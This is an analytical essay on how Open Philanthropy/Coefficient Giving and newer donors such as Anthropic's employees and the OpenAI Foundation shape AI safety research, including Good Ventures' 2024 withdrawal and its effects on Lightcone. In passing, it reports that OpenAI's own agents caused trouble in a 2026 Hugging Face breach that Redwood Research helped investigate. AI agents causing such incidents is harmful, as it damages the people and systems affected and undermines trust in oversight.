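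David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Open Philanthropy pushed back, according to Fortune. Funding records can reveal that five groups making the same recommendation share a donor, so readers don't mistake them for five independent opinions. But shared funding doesn't establish that the groups caused the public's distrust. People might distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or have had bad experiences with it. Testing Sacks's claim would require comparing public opinion before and after the groups' campaigns, or between places with more and less exposure to them.

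The records also don't show what the groups would have said without the money. For example, a researcher who already wanted to halt advanced AI in 2010 did not adopt that view to please a donor who gave them a grant in 2018. But the grant may still have affected public debate by paying for staff and helping the view reach a much larger audience.

Open Philanthropy accepted part of the criticism. In October 2025 it asked for more funders who could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. The independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work. Open Philanthropy also directed new donors to this fund and to Longview Philanthropy, which both advise donors independently of Open Philanthropy. That would reduce its control over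 the field, although donors could still choose to take Open Philanthropy's advice.

### Timing, uptake and resistance

Open Philanthropy began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was early to the field, but not to every part of it. Its benchmark grants came after Britain had set up an institute to test AI, and by its own account it was late to expand technical research.

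Uptake is strongest for tools and methods. Government institutes have used Cybench and worked on the kind of control research that Redwood developed, and OpenAI turned to Redwood when its own agents caused trouble. None of them needed Open Philanthropy's money, but they had their own reasons to want better tests and safeguards. The institutes' job was to find dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI had just suffered from it. The grants probably affected which methods they used more than whether they cared about the problem.

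In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy claims that its early commitment to AI safety contributed to greater public awareness of the risks, and cites its grantee the Center for AI Safety. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and several heads of AI companies signed it. Open Philanthropy's grant may well have helped the center gather the signatures, but ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and many people would have been thinking about the dangers of AI anyway.

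Resistance has been most effective in politics. Policymakers and companies could listen to Open Philanthropy's grantees without following their advice. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing models, but the governor vetoed it. A much-discussed series of Senate forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation that year. Berger admitted that he had not expected such an organised lobby against safety regulation, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped.

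Researchers inside the field have less room to refuse. A university professor can ignore a call for benchmarks and keep a salary, and a researcher at an AI company doesn't need a grant, but a small non-profit that thinks evaluations are a distraction has to find another donor or wait for Coefficient Giving's staff to change their minds. The staff can be persuaded. In the 2024 argument over benchmarks, a grantmaker agreed with much of the criticism. The next large call offered money for a wider range of technical work, but Berger attributed the change to progress in AI and a new team, so it is unclear how much the critics influenced it.

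## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some AI safety work

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, including some on AI safety. The affected groups had to find other money or change their plans, so what they did next is the best available test of how much power Good Ventures had. The test is imperfect because the FTX Future Fund, another large donor to the same groups, had collapsed in late 2022.

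### What Good Ventures announced

On 14 June, Berger (2024) reported in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. Berger apologised to the affected grantees and wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, although Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy.

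Good Ventures explained that it wanted a manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. In the discussion under Berger's post, Dustin Moskovitz added that unusual grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. For example, in 2019 Good Ventures funded a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. People in the city held the grant against Moskovitz, although he hadn't voted for Boudin. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker to handle controversial choices, but his team convinced him that critics would blame him for those as well.

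### What ended and what was already going unfunded

Good Ventures' announcement didn't include a full list of the areas it was leaving. Todd made his own list in December 2024, after helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His list covers work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding and other work that it wasn't funding or was funding only partly. The table combines his list with what Open Philanthropy's staff said.

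| Work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rationalist groups, including LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Funding ended |
| High-school outreach, such as the organisation Non-Trivial | Funding ended |
| Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation | Funding ended for many, according to Todd; Open Philanthropy said the limit covered only some kinds of advocacy |
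| Digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally | Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to make it a focus area, but Good Ventures declined |
| Think tanks outside the United States | No general withdrawal; many don't want to appear influenced by an American funder |
| Technical non-profits such as FAR.AI | Still funded, though Todd thought they received too little |

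The rationalist groups belong to a loose community of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worried about advanced AI long before most researchers did.

Todd guessed that many of the organisations on his list could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. He estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other groups to win a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund responded to the gap by recommending more than $19 million that round, above its initial target of $5–15 million. METR, which tests AI models, was drawing on the same outside donors as the groups that had lost Good Ventures' money, because it had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to prevent conflicts of interest.

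### Lightcone without its largest funders

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy had started to withdraw its support for Lightcone before the announcement. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* records a September 2022 award of $4.5 million over two years. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* records the next award, $2.96 million over two years, which included a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects.

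Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising appeal by its chief executive, Oliver Habryka. Most of the drop came before Good Ventures' announcement, and FTX accounts for some of it. Lightcone returned about half of what the FTX Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. It had also finished an expensive renovation of Lighthaven.

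It is also uncertain how much Open Philanthropy would have given Lightcone if Good Ventures had stayed. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, wrote that Good Ventures withdrew before his team had decided whether to continue the funding, or at what level. Rose thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, but suspected that extra money for it did less good than extra money for many other grantees.

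Individuals replaced some of the money. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave $1 million in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026) records $513,500 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. Open Philanthropy's last award had averaged $1.48 million a year, so Tallinn's grant replaced about a third of it:

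513,500 / 1,480,000 ≈ 35%

The Survival and Flourishing Fund couldn't easily give Lightcone more. About half of its evaluators had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Tallinn had also helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, and in return Lightcone would receive only half of the fund's later recommendations until it had made up $1.29 million.

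In 2025 Lightcone raised about $3.1 million in donations, enough to cover its costs, including a $1 million mortgage payment left over from 2024. It then asked for $2 million for 2026 and warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. The page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised, about $57,000 above that threshold, and Lightcone may have received donations elsewhere.

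Lightcone and MIRI both continued to reach the public after losing Good Ventures' money. Lightcone's work grew despite its smaller budget. LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024, and Lighthaven earned $3.2 million from events against costs of $3.6 million. Lightcone also built the website for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and helped to promote a bestselling book by MIRI's leaders on the danger of superintelligent AI.

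Lightcone had been developing Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to help more donors fund this kind of work. Habryka said he had largely stopped working on it because Open Philanthropy cut its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong, and that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged such projects for years. If so, Open Philanthropy had already made it harder for its grantees to find other funders when Good Ventures withdrew. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear it and that he also wanted these causes to have more funders.

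### Digital minds and right-leaning policy

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had less success replacing lost money. A few months after the announcement, a staff member estimated that the change had cost it significant funding for work on digital sentience. It had raised some money from others but had no long-term commitments. Its research on insect welfare, another area Good Ventures was leaving, did better because McCaleb's Navigation Fund promised to support it through 2026.

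Good Ventures then partly reversed its decision. On 1 October 2025, less than 16 months after the original announcement, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't think this was a huge change, because it was by then working with more donors who could fund such projects. A gap of this length might have kept a new organisation from starting, though a large one could move staff to other topics until funding returned.

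How far the limits on right-leaning work went is disputed. In 2024 Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants for AI governance and policy, replied that this was far from true. He confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, but his team recommended such projects to other donors, and he said good proposals were scarcer than money. Good Ventures still funded work with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships.

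Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had helped cause the shortage of proposals. Someone who hears that the field's largest donor avoids conservative work may never start a conservative think tank, so Muehlhauser's team would receive few applications. The shortage is consistent with both explanations. Muehlhauser knew better than Habryka which proposals had arrived, but neither could count the ones people had decided not to write.

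### Habryka's claim about what grantees dared to do

Habryka's broader complaint was that Good Ventures had rejected whole organisations, not just particular projects. He said several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed this to him. A group that did any work in an excluded area could lose its funding for everything else, with occasional exceptions if the excluded work was a small part of what it did.

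Such a rule would give Good Ventures influence far beyond the grants it ended. Suppose a non-profit gets $900,000 a year from Good Ventures and wants to add a $200,000 project on digital sentience. If Good Ventures refuses only that project, the non-profit has to find $200,000 elsewhere. If it drops the whole organisation, the non-profit has to find:

$900,000 + $200,000 = $1.1 million

The non-profit then has to raise five and a half times as much new money for the project. It may well drop the idea, and the published grants would not show that anyone had considered it.

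Habryka also argued that grantees had to guess where the limits were. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025) summarises his argument that a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A cautious grantee would avoid harmless topics as well as risky ones. Habryka said that parts of this account were speculative. Open Philanthropy declined to join the podcast where he made the case, but sent a written response.

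Moskovitz objected that people kept reducing his reasons to public relations. He wanted to make grants he could stand behind, and thought groups that wanted freedom to act as they chose should find donors who believed in their approach. But he deferred to Habryka on how grantees felt and accepted that his decisions had caused "a chilling effect", adding that this "wasn't what I was aiming for".

Muehlhauser thought that outsiders usually guessed wrong about why Open Philanthropy had refused a grant. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on major points, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. His team also compiled a list of examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies. When a reader questioned one writer's inclusion, Muehlhauser's colleague rechecked the list and found that it included two writers by mistake, because Open Philanthropy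 had never funded the publication they wrote for.

Those examples are evidence against a general fear of speaking out, but criticising an AI company is different from criticising Moskovitz or starting work that he has declined to fund. Rose's public praise for LessWrong is more relevant, because he was an Open Philanthropy employee and gave it after Good Ventures had withdrawn. He told readers who shared Lightcone's goals that they could reasonably consider it one of their best options for donations. Still, an employee with a secure job may feel freer to say this than a grantee whose renewal is due in three months.

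### How to look for self-censorship

People who hold back leave few records, and those who complain may not be typical. Habryka had lost his funding, so he had a grievance but also less to lose by speaking. Grantees who still depended on Good Ventures had no such grievance and more to lose. An outsider who heard only from these two groups could easily overestimate or underestimate the problem.

Grant renewal dates would allow a better comparison. In June 2024, some grantees were about to ask for more money, while others had two years of funding left. If the two groups had been similar before then, and the first group dropped more of its planned work on excluded topics, fear of losing the next grant would be a likely reason. Drafts and meeting notes would help show whether staff mentioned the funder when they dropped the work.

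The partial reversal in October 2025 allows a second check. If Good Ventures' grantees had been avoiding digital sentience, they should have started more projects on it after that date than similar groups with other funders did. Researchers would need to exclude projects that Good Ventures paid for directly, since those would show only the effect of new funding.

An anonymous survey could get around people's reluctance to admit holding back. Researchers would give half the grantees four harmless statements and ask only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four plus "I dropped a topic because a funder might dislike it." If the first group averaged 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference would suggest that about 30% had dropped a topic, without revealing which ones. AI safety has few organisations, though, so a reliable answer might require surveying many individual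 researchers.

### Lightcone Commons

In summer 2026 Habryka launched a new platform for coordinating donors, with money from Moskovitz. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) listed about $24 million in tentative pledges for the first round. Tallinn pledged $10 million, on condition that others gave as much, and Moskovitz pledged about $5 million, a fifth of the total. Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* put the expected grants at about $20 million. Four rounds of that size a year would total $80 million, or 8% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to grant in 2026.

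Each donor ranks the projects it wants to fund or the evaluators whose recommendations it will follow. The first evaluators include MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose Tallinn wants a group to receive $150,000 in total, Moskovitz wants it to receive $90,000, and Tallinn's budget is twice as large. Tallinn pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 and Moskovitz pays $30,000. Tallinn then pays the remaining $60,000 alone.

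No donor can veto another's grant. If Moskovitz refused to support this group, Tallinn would pay the full $150,000 and the group would lose nothing, but Tallinn would have $30,000 less for projects further down his list. The platform gives rejected groups a better fallback only to the extent that other donors have money to spare, and Tallinn alone accounts for about 40% of the first round's pledges.

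### How much power the withdrawal revealed

Moskovitz and Tuna, more than Open Philanthropy's staff, had the power to withdraw. Muehlhauser wrote that in about a year his team had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on global catastrophic risks, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. But those donors turned down most of the team's recommendations, so the staff's approval helped a group much less without Good Ventures' money behind it.

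Lightcone survived Good Ventures' withdrawal, even though FTX's collapse had already removed another major funder. It had a well-known website, some wealthy supporters and a venue it could rent out. Even so, it took years of appeals to replace the lost money, and it gave up much of its work helping other donors fund the field. A new group studying digital sentience in 2024 would have had few of these advantages, so a refusal from Good Ventures could have ended its plans before outsiders heard of them.

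## What AI companies, governments and new donors can decide

A group that loses a grant can look for another donor, but no donor can give AI safety researchers access to an unreleased model or the power to make its developer act on their findings. AI companies control that access, and governments can sometimes force a company to act. New donors with far more wealth than Moskovitz and Tuna are also preparing to give.

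### What companies control

Anyone with an account can send questions to a released model and read its answers. To find out why the model gave those answers, researchers often need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To test whether a training method made a model deceptive, they may need the original data and enough computing power to train it again. A company can refuse to share any of this, however large the researchers' grant is.

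OpenAI chose Redwood Research to help investigate the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Smith reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The grant helped Redwood maintain a team capable of this work, but Coefficient Giving could not give that team access to OpenAI's systems.

Researchers whom a company turns away can still study the models whose weights some other developers publish. Those models are good enough for many questions about how language models work in general, but they are little use for testing whether the company's own safeguards hold. The company therefore has the strongest bargaining position on the questions that concern it most.

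Companies also decide what their own staff study and publish. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. Its researchers can therefore study models that outsiders can't inspect, but outsiders learn only what Anthropic chooses to release. When a company hires someone whose training a foundation funded, the company then decides what that person works on.

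A company can't make the public believe its safety claims, however, which gives outsiders some power. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of its models. The revision recommends that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. A respected reviewer can refuse if a company offers too little access, though the company may then find a less demanding reviewer.

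### What governments control

Governments can make a recommendation legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A foundation could pay for the research behind such a rule but couldn't fine a company for breaking it.

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. But where no law requires a company to provide access, testers depend on its cooperation. They may learn more than an outside non-profit would but still be unable to delay a release.

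Berger told Smith that philanthropy could build expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it had supported. That could let a foundation influence a government it doesn't fund. But ministers and legislators decide what those people work on once they become officials.

### Shared control in the Alignment Project

The British institute's Alignment Project divides control among governments, companies and philanthropies. Its first round attracted more than 800 applications and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Roughly one application in 13 succeeded, and the average award was about:

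£27 million / 60 = £450,000

Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at about £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total.

Each kind of backer can affect the research at a different point. Applicants propose the projects, and the institute's alignment team can help shape them. The project also has an advisory board of experts. Successful applicants may get cloud computing and credits for commercial models, which allow experiments that few universities could afford. Private funders can invest in research that might become a business.

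The project's website doesn't explain how much say each backer has over the awards, which matters more than OpenAI's 21% share. If all the money is pooled and no backer has a veto, OpenAI could help pay for research that embarrasses it. If each backer picks its own projects, the round is closer to a dozen separate donors using the same application form. Records of which proposals each backer supported or opposed would show how much influence each one had.

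Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the project but warned against letting foreign technology companies gain undue influence. He was mainly concerned about who owns the infrastructure and governs national data. His warning isn't evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft steered any of the awards.

Coefficient Giving isn't among the named backers, so a large open round went ahead without its direct support. However, one backer is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Open Philanthropy had directed donors to. Governments and companies can evidently organise a research agenda without the field's largest philanthropic funder, but they may still rely partly on its network.

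It is less clear that they will keep doing so. In February 2026 Capacity expected a second round later in the year, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. More than 700 applicants to the first round received no award. Funding 100 of them at the average amount would cost Coefficient Giving £45 million (about $58 million), or 6% of what it expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, and would support more projects than the original round did. Comparing the winners with the applicants who narrowly missed out would also show how much the awards changed what people studied.

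### Anthropic's listing and pledges

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026). The listing put a market price on three sources of charitable money, and the table values each of them at that price.

| Source | Value | When the money could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
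| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $66 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Founders may have to hold most of their shares for up to a year, and can revoke the pledge |

The fund received 846.8 million shares, which was 5% of the company in June 2026. Using the rounder valuation at listing, its stake is worth:

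0.05 × $1.5 trillion = $75 billion

If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, it would give away:

0.05 × $75 billion = $3.75 billion

The payout is more than twice the $1.78 billion that philanthropists were expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Less than 6% of it would be enough to reduce Coefficient Giving's share of that total to 50%.

But the fund is not reserved for AI safety. It also doesn't have to pay out 5%, roughly the minimum that US law sets for private foundations, because it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it might make large donations to traditional non-profits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is helping workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic already does its safety research in-house, so it may see less need to pay for such research through the fund.

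Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above a baseline. That baseline is reportedly the listing price, so the first increase could come at $124.50. The shares fell from $97.17 at the end of their first day to $87.64 two trading days later. At these prices, a one-dollar change in the share price changes the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match by about $1.6 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in a year.

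The employees' money may reach non-profits sooner than the fund's. About half of the staff take part in the company's donation programme, which matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Employees can put shares in donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts to charity, and face no annual deadline for giving that money away. They also have many causes to choose from, and the Associated Press reports that groups working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare are also hoping for donations.

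Anthropic's founders have promised the most money, but their commitments are the least firm. The company's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could eventually become much larger funders of AI safety than Moskovitz and Tuna, but non-profits can't hire staff on the basis of these pledges.

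### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint the board of a leading AI company, which Coefficient Giving can't do. If the foundation thought OpenAI was releasing models too quickly, it could replace the directors instead of funding a report about the danger. But it also owns 26% of OpenAI, according to the Axios reporter Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Its wealth therefore depends on OpenAI's success, and slowing the company down would cost it money.

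At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of their value. Its giving has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese financial site, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The grants are part of an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to what the foundation calls AI resilience.

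AI resilience overlaps with AI safety but isn't the same. The OpenAI Foundation describes it as practical technical work to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks, which could include much that an AI safety specialist would leave out. Some of the foundation's other giving is clearly outside AI safety. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism. Counting everything the foundation gives would therefore exaggerate how much it competes with Coefficient Giving's safety grants.

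The two funders compete for staff. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI against disease. Berger told Smith that the two organisations share notes and that many of their initial subjects are the same. If the foundation relies on people who learned grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, it may make similar choices even though its money comes from elsewhere.

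### Whether the new money will be independent

An AI company's employees may hesitate to fund groups that want to slow the company down. Suppose one of them has pledged shares worth $10 million, and a non-profit campaigns for a law that would cut the share price by 20%. If the campaign succeeds, the employee has $2 million less to give away. Someone who cares only about doing good might still support the law, but only if they believed it would do more good than donating the $2 million.

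The money can lean one way even if donors aren't acting out of self-interest. People who join Anthropic mostly think that a careful company should be building advanced AI, so they will probably find groups that agree more convincing. Transformer predicted that groups running tests for the company's safety policy or doing alignment research would gain most from Anthropic's wealth. It expected little to go to MIRI or to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. It also expected little to go to groups that oppose regulation, so the donors' preferences wouldn't fully match the industry's.

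The problem is most serious for groups that check companies' work. Anthropic's revised policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for non-profits that might review it. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei.

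Non-profits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. METR's rule protects its reputation but leaves it with fewer possible donors, and the rule will exclude more of the field's money as AI wealth spreads.

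Coefficient Giving has a potential conflict too, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into an unnamed non-profit to avoid profiting personally. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* puts the stake at roughly $500 million and says it went to "his charity" in 2025. Good Ventures is an obvious candidate, but neither account identifies it as the owner.

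The stake may have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic was worth $380 billion after raising money in February 2026. If the $500 million estimate dates from that valuation or an earlier one, and the non-profit kept its shares, at the listing price they would be worth at least:

$500 million × 1,500 / 380 ≈ $2 billion

This doesn't account for new shares, which would have diluted the stake. Giving up the personal profit removes one motive for favouring Anthropic, but a non-profit that holds the shares can still do more of its work when their price rises.

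Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that Coefficient Giving had less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. A refusal alone doesn't show who is right, because a funder with no Anthropic shares might also think that a campaign for a pause was a poor use of money. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face breach is also weak evidence, since it concerned Anthropic's rival. Better evidence would be what happened when a grantee that had published damaging findings about Anthropic came up for renewal.

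There is also a good case for the new donors. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a sharp critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic's employees using their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than almost anyone. Thousands of people deciding separately should also fund a wider range of ideas than one organisation would, including some that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

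How much new donors widen the options of groups that Coefficient Giving has rejected depends on where they give. If new donors added $300 million to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 philanthropic total would fall from 56% to 48% whoever received the money. But if $270 million went to groups that Coefficient Giving already supports, the rejected groups would have only $30 million to compete for. They would have $150 million if the new donors split their money evenly between the two sets of groups.

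Several donors can also cut their funding at once. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Having three donors may not protect a non-profit if they are Anthropic's employees, the OpenAI Foundation and a philanthropist who holds Anthropic shares. If AI companies' shares fell by 40%, all three could cut their grants in the same year. The non-profit would probably keep what it had already received, unlike FTX's grantees, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately.

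### What happened in biosecurity

Open Philanthropy also funds biosecurity, the effort to prevent and prepare for dangerous outbreaks, where governments spend far more. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion over ten years, an average of $560 million a year, for the US government to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other weapons. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a policy research group, $16 million over three years. That was $5.3 million a year, about a hundredth of the average yearly funding for that one government programme.

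A private funder can outspend the smallest public institutions. Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million. A single Open Philanthropy grant was paying one research group nearly four times as much each year as governments spent on running the treaty.

In a 2019 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued that Open Philanthropy's money was pulling the field towards the wrong risks. The funder focused on global catastrophic biological risks, meaning events that could do lasting damage to civilisation. Lentzos thought these were among the least likely biological risks, which also include natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and smaller attacks. She wrote that the grants were "absorbing much of the field's experienced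 research capacity" and could "irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking".

She also objected that Open Philanthropy's large grants gave a few groups more influence than their rivals. The funder didn't answer to governments, and it had become powerful in international biosecurity faster than scholars could study its effects.

Her argument about priorities depends on how unlikely the worst events are. If a smaller outbreak has a 10% chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A catastrophe that would kill a billion people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year if its annual chance is one in 100,000, but only 100 if its chance is one in 10 million. Nobody can measure chances that small directly, so one careful expert could spend the money on smaller outbreaks and another could spend it on catastrophes.

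Lentzos had reasons for choosing a low number. She has argued that engineering a dangerous virus is hard even for specialists, and that terrorists have little interest in weapons of mass destruction made this way. AI may have weakened her first argument. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that leading AI systems outperformed human experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens. But better tools don't give anyone a motive, and carrying out the work in a laboratory is harder than giving good advice about it.

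The evidence that the grants changed what researchers work on is suggestive but thin. One commentator who had spoken privately to biosecurity researchers reported that the money had brought newcomers into the field and redirected some established researchers. The researchers were pleased to have a major new funder but uneasy about how suddenly it had changed what was easiest to get funded. These are second-hand impressions from an unknown number of people. A stronger test would compare the topics of grantees' papers before and after their grants with those of similar researchers who got none, as Myers did for NIH.

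Even a clear shift in topics wouldn't prove Lentzos right about the harm. Open Philanthropy's hiring hurt work on ordinary outbreaks if it took experienced people from that work and nobody replaced them, but not if those it hired would otherwise have left biosecurity. Some of the people who moved may also have been persuaded by the arguments, and governments too use funding to influence what researchers study.

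The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, so Open Philanthropy was not the first to worry about biological catastrophe. The best sign that governments had adopted its priorities would be that they moved their own budgets towards the catastrophic risks it favoured, but Lentzos's case concerns researchers' attention more than public spending. Her essay is itself an example of resistance, since she had a university post and could criticise the funder openly, which would have been harder for someone whose salary depended on its next grant.

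### What Coefficient Giving could steer with a small share

Open Philanthropy could affect biosecurity research with such a small share because most government money wasn't available for it. An official with a budget for vaccines can't usually spend it on policy scholars. AI safety could come to look similar. Suppose companies spend $6 billion a year on their own safety staff, governments spend $1 billion, other donors give $2 billion and Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's budget share is 10%. If governments offer only $200 million of their money as grants, its share of what outside researchers can apply for is:

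s = 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.2) ≈ 31%

Coefficient Giving's share could be even higher on a neglected question. If it put $50 million, a twentieth of its budget, into a subject to which everyone else gave $10 million, it would supply 83% of the money. It could do this for policy research, theory, training programmes and experiments on models with public weights. It would have much less power over how companies train and release their best models, where researchers need permission or a change in the law.

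Coefficient Giving may also steer some of the new donors' money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. A newly rich engineer with a demanding job may ask one of them for advice rather than spend months learning to judge research proposals. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

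Budget figures could miss much of the influence a funder has through advice. If new donors added $500 million to the 2026 total, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 44%. If they followed its recommendations for $200 million of that, Coefficient Giving would have directed or guided 53% of the total. But donors can ignore an adviser more easily than a grantee can ignore a funder, as Muehlhauser's team found after Good Ventures withdrew.
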